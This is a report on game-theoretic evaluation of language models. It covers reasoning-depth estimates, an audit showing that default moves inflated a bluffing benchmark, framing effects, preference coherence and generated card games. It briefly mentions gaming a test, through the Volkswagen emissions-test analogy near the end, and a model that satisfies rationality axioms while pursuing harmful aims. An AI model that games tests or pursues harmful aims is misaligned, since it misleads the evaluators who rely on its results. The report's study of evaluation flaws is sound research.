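Level-k models relax a different assumption, that players expect others to be fully rational. In one contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22, a level-3 player picks 15, and higher levels move toward the equilibrium, in which everyone picks 0.

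*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses this contest and two similar games to estimate how many steps of reasoning models take. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a model as more rational the closer its number is to equilibrium. This makes some sense because its models play copies of themselves, but against level-1 players the best choice is about 22, and a player who picks the equilibrium number, 0, will lose.

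Their benchmark also counts defection as rational in one-shot and fixed-length Prisoner's Dilemmas, but another part gives credit for joint efficiency when the dilemma repeats indefinitely. A model that always cooperated would get the lowest score in the one-shot and fixed-length games and the highest in the indefinitely repeated ones.

### Estimating depth for 22 models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combined noisy choice with limited reasoning. They tested 22 models on 13 games, ranging from zero-sum contests to games with hidden information, with 30 trials for each model and game. In their formula, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

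$$p(a) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!} \cdot \frac{e^{\gamma k U_k(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\gamma k U_k(a')}}.$$

The first fraction is the share of players at level $k$ if the average level is $\tau$. The second is the logit rule again, with $U_k(a)$ the payoff a level-$k$ player expects against a mixture of lower levels. $\gamma$ controls how much more precisely players at higher levels choose. The researchers fitted $\tau$ and $\gamma$ to each model's choices and treated $\tau$ as that model's depth of strategic reasoning.

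OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best, ranking first or joint first in six, seven and five games respectively. But the estimates varied widely between games:

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

It seems unlikely that o1 reasons almost five steps ahead in one game and hardly at all in another. Jia and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that o1 habitually looked for the action whose worst possible outcome was least bad, an approach that suits competitive games better than cooperative ones. DeepSeek-R1 usually assumed that the other player would pursue its own payoff without trying to hurt DeepSeek-R1. Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead to better choices, and asking models to reason step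 by step helped some and hurt others.

The formula can also make a model's preferences look like shallow reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players at every level above 0 prefer to defect, so the formula never predicts cooperation with a probability above 50%. A model that always cooperated because it gave weight to its partner's payoff would get a $\tau$ of 0, as if it were choosing at random.

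High estimates can be just as ambiguous. Several models have the same estimated depth, 4.225, in the games with uncertain payoffs, which would happen if they all made the same choice in every trial. If one step of reasoning is enough to find that choice, we can't tell from the data whether a model took one step or twenty.

### An audit of a bluffing benchmark

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun used quantal response equilibrium to compare the strategic sophistication of seven language models. They then checked the results against the raw transcripts of 1,855 games and withdrew many of their conclusions.

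The main game is called Strategic Claim. Each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a challenger who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the other player gains 2.

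The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), including any hidden reasoning. Some models used the whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software didn't report an error but recorded a default move:

| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 78% |
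| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half the item's value | 89% |

The software's default move, used when a model failed to answer, also accounted for 86% of GPT-5 mini's moves in Strategic Claim. The original paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the software had made most of those defections. In the auction, the default bid was half the item's value, which is also the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer looked like a perfect bidder. In Strategic Claim, wins against opponents that failed to answer inflated other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points.

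The equilibrium target was also wrong. The original paper said that players with a number from 1 to 3 should bluff 34.0% of the time in equilibrium, but it derived this figure from payoffs that the game didn't use. For the actual payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found an equilibrium in which a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. Players with 1, 2 or 3 therefore bluff 2/3 of the time.

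We can check part of this by hand. A player claims 6 either when they have a 6, which has probability 1/6, or when they have a 1 and bluff, which they do half the time, for a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. One in three claims of 6 is therefore a bluff, and a challenge earns 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0 on average. The opponent is indifferent between challenging and not challenging, as a mixed equilibrium requires.

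The recorded bluff rate fell to 34.4% by the last two rounds, but default moves, which are never bluffs, lowered this average. Among real answers, the rate in those rounds was 51.5%. The original paper mistook the recorded fall for convergence to equilibrium.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared several ways of predicting whether a model with a number from 1 to 3 would bluff. They fitted each method to about 70% of the games and tested it on the rest. The simplest method was a single bluff rate for each model. Converting their results to the typical (geometric mean) probability that each method gave to the model's actual choice gives:

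| Model | Bluff rate | Fitted rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 70% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 41% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 54% | 50% |

The equilibrium rate did about as well as the fitted rate only for models that happened to bluff about two-thirds of the time. An equilibrium player would always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, but none of the models followed this rule. Claude Haiku, for example, bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s.

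The fitted rate predicted only slightly better than a coin toss for four of the five models, and it doesn't explain why a model bluffs. The quantal response fits did poorly, but their formula still uses the original paper's incorrect payoffs, so the results are weak evidence against quantal response equilibrium in general, though strong evidence against reading these $\lambda$ values as measures of rationality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 99.5% of rounds but got a $\lambda$ of 0, the value for a player who chooses at random.

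### The same game in different words

If two prompts describe the same payoffs, they describe the same game and have the same equilibria. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested this by rewriting Strategic Claim in formal academic language and as a bare list of payoffs. Models played ten games against themselves with each prompt. These are the bluff rates with a number from 1 to 3:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
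|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 59% |
| Formal | 67% | 59% |
| Payoffs only | 65% | 58% |

The original paper reported that both models stopped bluffing completely under the new prompts. But its analysis code read from a field that wasn't recorded for those prompts, and it counted the missing data as zero.

The new prompts differed from the original in more than style. Only the original used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, while the new prompts showed the range of permitted claims in every round, so we can't say which change affected GPT-4o mini. Still, an evaluator who used only the original prompt would have concluded that Claude Haiku bluffs far more than GPT-4o mini, whereas with the formal prompt GPT-4o mini bluffs more.

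*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger effect across 82 models. The models voted in a scenario that set individual interest against group interest. Their answers favoured one option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one.

A rational player can sometimes respond to wording. In the bandwidth game from the start of this report, it is an equilibrium for both firms to buy High, and also for both to buy Low. If a description makes High sound like the obvious choice, each firm may reasonably expect the other to buy it. Such expectations might explain why wording changes choices in some voting scenarios, but they can't explain a change in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best action doesn't depend on what the partner does.

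### Do models have coherent preferences?

Economists judge whether a person has a utility function from choices alone, by checking whether those choices satisfy certain axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists four that researchers use to test language models. Completeness requires that the model can compare any two options, and transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change, and independence requires the model to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. A player whose choices satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, a model's architecture doesn't guarantee that it satisfies such axioms, so researchers have to test whether it does.

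Some evidence suggests that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. This pattern appeared in *Utility Engineering* (2025), where Mazeika and colleagues collected models' choices across many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved in further experiments.

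Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that $10 would make up for getting the second instead of the first. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. These were estimates of someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict the results in *Utility Engineering*. But they show that a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent numbers, which matters because mixed equilibria depend on the numbers.

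*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that earlier research found widespread violations of the axioms, but substantially fewer when models reasoned more before answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of such tests also vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

Coherence supports the assumption of stable preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences match the points in a game. A model with a perfectly coherent aversion to lying would never bluff in Strategic Claim, so an equilibrium calculated from the points would predict its play badly. *Revealed Rationality* makes the related safety point that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing harmful aims.

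### Skill in games nobody has seen before

Research on older models gave little reason to expect rational play. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025), a survey, reports that models such as GPT-4 struggled to choose the best action consistently even when each player had only two options. Success in a famous game may not show rational play either, since the solution may have been in the model's training data.

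Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (*GENSTRAT*, 2026) avoided famous games by writing software that generates new two-player, zero-sum card games. One game has eight cards, two rounds of betting, a chance to peek at the opponent's hand at the risk of paying a chip, and a penalty for every king held at the end. The researchers generated 12,351 games, kept 2,000 that passed checks for balance and length, and selected 50 that differed as much as possible. Twelve models then played 40,412 matches of one deal each, with instructions to maximise their expected chips. When the software couldn't read a move, it played a random legal one, which happened for at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

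GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, though its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B was far behind the rest. The ranking carried over well to other games:

| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten new games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, pooled | 0.95 |

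These correlations are much higher than those between chess, poker and Werewolf in Game Arena, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.62. The new games share an engine and a prompt format, which removes some of the differences that can change how models rank. The wide gap between the strongest and weakest models also makes a high correlation more likely. Shadarevian and colleagues partly address this by controlling for the models' scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard based on users' votes. With this control, the correlation for the last row was 0.90, but because there were only ten models, the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

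The results also help show whether models find the best action. The researchers could solve 27 of the 50 games exactly. Against an equilibrium opponent in those games, the five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made a best response in 99.1% of its decisions. But the models rarely randomised, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. An equilibrium opponent doesn't exploit this predictability, as with the frequency mistakes in poker discussed earlier.

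Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the strongest models' predictability. They calculated this by letting the opponent exploit a model's choices while assuming its other moves follow the equilibrium. An opponent who could exploit all of a model's habits at once might win more. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close to equilibrium the models play in them.

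### Optimising well with poor beliefs

Another experiment in *GENSTRAT* helps separate optimisation from beliefs. Models played against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy in the prompt and sometimes without it. In five games, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible responses and scored each model from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
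|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew what their opponent would do, they found nearly perfect replies. They scored lower without that information, but this isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because even a perfect reasoner learns little about an opponent from a single deal. Scores above 1 are due to luck in the deals.

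Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave models more chance to learn by having them play repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. One bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move its last move beats, so a win with rock led to scissors. Against this bot, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost on average, while the six language models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst.

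The models did better than people against another bot, which repeated winning moves. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models use some of the same rules of thumb as people but apply them more rigidly. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may adapt better.

### The "as if" defence

Economists often defend rational-player models by saying that such models only need to describe behaviour. Milton Friedman gave the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he could solve the equations of motion, although he has never learned them. Kovařík and colleagues likewise treat the tested system in their evaluation game as if it were a rational player.

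The defence is most convincing when something has pushed behaviour towards the best action. Years of practice do this for the billiard player, and reinforcement learning can do it for a model that trains repeatedly on one game. A general-purpose model given a new payoff table has had no such practice, although the *GENSTRAT* results suggest that the strongest models now need very little practice in small zero-sum games.

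One objection is that "as if" explanations are too easy to find once the behaviour is known. If a model always cooperates, we can say that it maximises the number of times it cooperates. To make a real prediction, an evaluator has to fix the utility function in advance, ideally from other data, and then predict choices better than a simple rule does. The "as if" defence did poorly in the audit's bluffing game, where a constant bluff rate predicted choices at least as well as every strategic theory did.

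Evaluators can also assume rationality as a precaution, to prepare for a clever opponent. This works in two-player zero-sum games, where the opponent's best response is also the worst case for the tested system. It can fail in other games, where the most damaging strategy may gain the opponent nothing, as when the customer in the software inspection game always cheats.

### Who is the player?

The system that makes a move usually includes more than the trained model we have so far treated as the player. When Jia and colleagues told models to adopt a persona, GPT-4o's estimated reasoning depth rose for a female persona, while Gemini 2.0's fell for a homosexual or bisexual one. In the audit, the defections in most of Kimi K2's rounds effectively came from the software around the model. For most measurements, it is therefore best to treat the whole tested system, including its prompt and tools,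 as the player. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research on strategic behaviour has used models with a scripted prompt and no tools, so its findings may not apply to the same models once a company has turned them into agents.

For some questions, it may be better to treat the network's weights as the player. Suppose two copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma with identical prompts and no randomness. They must make the same move, so they get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium if each copy is a separate player, but if the weights are the player, one player is choosing a rule for both seats and does better by cooperating. Tests in which a model plays itself are therefore ambiguous, because a high cooperation rate could reflect concern for a partner or reasoning about a copy.

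The company that builds or uses the system can also be the player. In the earlier example, tough and flexible negotiators had equal payoffs when 60% of negotiators were tough. That equilibrium is a sensible prediction even if the negotiators are simple programs that never adapt, as long as the companies that use them switch to whichever type earns more. The rationality assumptions then apply to the companies, which usually have clearer aims than a language model and more time to learn from results.

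In the Volkswagen case, the company wanted to pass the emissions test. The cars had no preferences, so an evaluator who looked for goals only in the cars would have been studying the wrong player.
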